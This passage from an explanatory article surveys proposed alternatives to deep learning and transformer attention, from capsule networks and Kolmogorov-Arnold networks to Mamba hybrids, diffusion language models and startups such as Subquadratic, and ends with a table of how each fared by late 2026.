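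The capsule network misclassified 10.6 percent of small color photographs in a ten-category test, well behind the best convolutional networks. Capsules also ran badly on AI chips, as Hooker pointed out. In 2019 a South Korean team tested several ways of adjusting the connections and found that they often did worse than setting the connections uniformly or at random. This undermined the main idea, and most researchers moved on.

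Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022, which drops the backward pass, misclassified about 1.4 percent of the MNIST digits. This was roughly the same as backpropagation with a similar network, but it took about three times as many passes through the data. On color photographs, its best error rate was 41 percent, against 37 percent for backpropagation. Hinton suggested it mainly for low-power analog hardware whose exact workings nobody can calculate, because backpropagation would fail there, so people who design such hardware still have a reason to study it.

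Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues announced in 2024, put an adjustable curve on every connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. The network then only has to add. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only squares:

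*x* × *y* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²] ÷ 4.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) combine addition with learned functions of a single variable. Two numbers can be multiplied this way by subtracting the square of their difference from the square of their sum, then dividing by 4. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) ÷ 4 = 15. Liu and colleagues reported that a KAN solved one physics equation 100 times more accurately than an ordinary neural network, using one-hundredth as many adjustable values, though KANs typically took about ten times as long to train.

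That comparison didn't use equal amounts of computation. A few months later, *KAN or MLP*, by Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang, compared the two kinds of network with the same number of adjustable values or operations. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, sound and tables. KANs did better only at fitting formulas, and that lead disappeared when the ordinary network used the same kind of curve. KANs still appeal to scientists who want to read a formula off the finished network.

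### Why attention gets expensive

Attention compares each text fragment with every earlier one and with itself, so a text of *N* fragments takes

*N* × (*N* + 1) ÷ 2 comparisons.

Doubling the number of fragments roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A thousand fragments need about 500,000 comparisons, 2,000 need about 2 million, and a million need about 500 billion.

A state-space model reads the text in order and updates a summary of fixed size, called the state:

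new state = keep × old state + write × new fragment.

Each fragment takes the same amount of work however long the text is, so doubling the length only doubles the total. If "keep" were always 0.9, only half a percent of a fragment's influence would remain after 50 steps. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, "keep" and "write" depend on the fragment being read, so the model can hold on to a name and skip a filler word. Their largest model, with about 3 billion weights, matched transformers twice its size.

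The fixed size is also the weakness, because a state-space model may have overwritten a reference number from page 2 of a contract by page 40, while a transformer can still look back at it. Developers therefore began to combine the two. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that use mostly the newer Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers, to carry information along the text.

### Hybrids from Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot

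Some developers use linear attention for the same purpose. It rearranges the arithmetic of attention so that the layer also keeps a fixed-size memory. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes how Moonshot uses it, and the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team gives the layout of Qwen3.8. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the weights for Nvidia's largest model, and another note by Raschka gives the layer counts.

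| Model | Total weights | Mamba or linear-attention layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 billion | 48 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 69 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |

Kimi (2026) concedes in its announcement that K3 trails the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies behind those models don't publish their designs, so the public can't tell whether the models use similar layers.

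Nvidia reports that its hybrid model produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, with similar accuracy. Nvidia ran its own model on different software from the others, which may account for part of the gap. The model was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid.

It wasn't obvious that linear attention would work at this size. According to the newsletter The Kaitchup, Alibaba's first attempt, Qwen3-Next, did worse than an older Alibaba model with less than half as many weights, though Qwen3-Next had also trained on less than half as much text. The newsletter cited the much larger Qwen3.5 as clear evidence that the approach scales.

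The Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention for a time. Its first large model combined linear and full attention, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention throughout. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun explained that small hybrids had looked just as good as full-attention models on the usual tests, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match, but couldn't tell whether the fix would hold in a still larger model. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding, and the software for it was immature. In theory it needs less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand fragments, but MiniMax wasn't getting the full saving in practice.

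MiniMax also tried limiting some layers to the most recent text. *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* (Raschka) reports that this version scored 72 on one long-text test, compared with 90 for full attention. Some people concluded that efficient attention had no future. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a blog post by a developer of hybrids, objected that MiniMax hadn't said so. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention.

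MiniMax gave up full attention again within eight months. Its M3 model uses sparse attention to pick out the relevant text, as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp does. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, reports that the method matched full attention on standard tests of a model with 109 billion weights. With a million fragments of text, it reduced the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4.

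However, the step that chooses the relevant parts still scores the whole text, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Lai and colleagues' formula implies that this step accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining computation at a million fragments, and that the method could never reduce computation more than about 32-fold. Hybrids have a similar limit. If 24 of 93 layers use full attention, eliminating the attention computation in the others would reduce the total only about fourfold. Moonshot dealt with this in November 2026 by switching those 24 layers to DeepSeek's sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has used Moonshot's linear layer in a GLM model.

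State-space models and their relatives therefore spread as components of transformers built by other groups. These hybrids are all still many-layered networks trained by gradient descent. The MiniMax episode also shows that small experiments can miss a weakness as easily as a strength.

### Writing all the words at once

Most language models generate text one fragment at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats. An ordinary model needs a thousand sequential steps to generate a thousand fragments, but a diffusion model might finish in 50 rounds. Each round processes the whole passage, so a diffusion model can be faster without doing less computation.

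In February 2025 the American startup Inception offered a commercial diffusion language model, and Chinese researchers released LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size. Google demonstrated an experimental version that May. Ant Group later built diffusion models with up to 100 billion weights by converting existing models that wrote text one fragment at a time. LLaDA is itself a transformer, so diffusion is mainly an alternative to writing text in sequence, rather than to the transformer. It probably has the best chance where speed matters most, such as completing code as a programmer types.

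### Subquadratic and Accelerated Understanding

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, launched publicly in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a model called SubQ. The company says that SubQ's sparse attention selects the relevant text without scoring all of it, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Its chief executive at the time, Justin Dangel, predicted in The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* that nobody would be building on transformers in a few years. But SiliconANGLE (2026) interviewed the founders and described SubQ as "a proprietary transformer architecture".

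In June the company conceded that it had not trained SubQ from scratch. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) explains that the team took an existing model with open weights, replaced its attention mechanism and continued training it on about a trillion tokens. This is a common way to save money, but SubQ therefore inherited much of its ability from an ordinary transformer.

Subquadratic asked Appen to test the model, and Appen found that its attention ran 56 times as fast as a standard dense method on a million fragments. Verdict reports that Appen also found near-perfect retrieval at 12 million fragments, but Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* says that Appen tested only up to 2 million. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Subquadratic may have built something useful but hasn't shown that it solved the problem of computation growing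 with the square of the input length.

The next model, Savant, went on general release in December and could take in up to 4 million fragments. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) claims that each attention layer does 23 times less work than dense attention at 128,000 fragments and 575 times less at 4 million. The advantage grows almost as fast as the length of the text, as it should if the layer's work grows linearly with length, but these are the company's own figures. Savant scored 66.4 percent on a programming test, between Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 (59.9) and Sonnet 5.5 (71.0).

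Alex Whedon, now chief executive, told Dotson that business customers typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 fragments of text even when a model accepts a million (*Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, 2026). He thinks they would get better results by using more. If he is wrong, Savant, the entrant, will overshoot by offering a longer context than its customers can use.

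Accelerated Understanding, which Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik launched in August 2026, has moved further from the transformer. Its model uses neural operators, which predict how a physical quantity changes over space and time. A common kind breaks a pattern, such as the temperature across a chip, into waves of different lengths, adjusts each wave with trained weights, and adds the waves back together. Because the weights apply to the waves, not to grid points, the same network can work on a finer grid.

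According to Reuters' *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe*, the company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about 5 million times what leading language models accept. The comparison is loose because a cube with 17,100 points along each side contains 5 trillion points, and neighboring points in a physical system are usually much alike, unlike the words of a novel. The founders plan to sell to businesses for work such as chip design and weather prediction, which could give them a foothold because language models can't do these calculations directly. But neural operators are many-layered networks trained by gradient descent, so if the company succeeded, it would have replaced the transformer in physics but not deep learning.

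### Two faded, four kept a niche

In the table, "niche" means that people still use or develop a method for something narrower than its supporters first hoped. "Absorbed" means that mainstream models now contain the method.

| Challenger | Year | What it would replace | Largest test described here | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta, Thousand Brains Project | 2005 | deep learning | 77 household objects | niche |
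| Vicarious | 2010 | deep learning | reCAPTCHAs, text in photographs | faded |
| Bayesian program learning | 2015 | deep learning | handwritten characters | niche |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | convolutional networks | small photographs | faded |
| Forward-forward | 2022 | backpropagation | small photographs | niche |
| State-space models (Mamba) | 2023 | attention | 550 billion weights, in a hybrid | absorbed |
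| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | 2024 | ordinary layers | formulas, small general tests | niche |
| Diffusion language models | 2025 | writing in sequence | 100 billion weights | open |
| Subquadratic | 2026 | dense attention | 12 million fragments of text (company's claim) | open |
| Accelerated Understanding | 2026 | transformers, for physics | 5 trillion values (company's claim) | open |

None of the ten has replaced what it challenged. Some of the labels are debatable. A stricter judge would move forward-forward, and perhaps Numenta, to "faded", because a niche among researchers has no customers. BDH-CQ, the tiny reasoning models and LeCun's JEPA designs would be three more open cases.

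Seven settled cases are too few to give a precise base rate. If every challenger had a 35 percent chance of winning, all seven would still fail about 5 percent of the time (0.65⁷). Only three of the seven tried to do without deep learning, and all three would fail about as often even if each had a 63 percent chance of winning. Nobody believes the odds are that good, but that doubt has to rest on other evidence.

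The rule also excludes any winner, because a method that wins becomes the incumbent. AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 both challenged an established method and attracted wide attention. Adding them would make two wins among nine settled cases, both for deep learning. The requirement of press coverage also leaves out the obscure research that Byrnes expects to matter most.

A similar list from 2005 would probably have put neural networks under "niche", because they were used to read checks, or under "faded", given how conference reviewers treated them. AlexNet came 26 years after backpropagation became well known in 1986. The four methods that now have a niche have had less time than that. Numenta is 21 years old, and the other three are 11 or younger.
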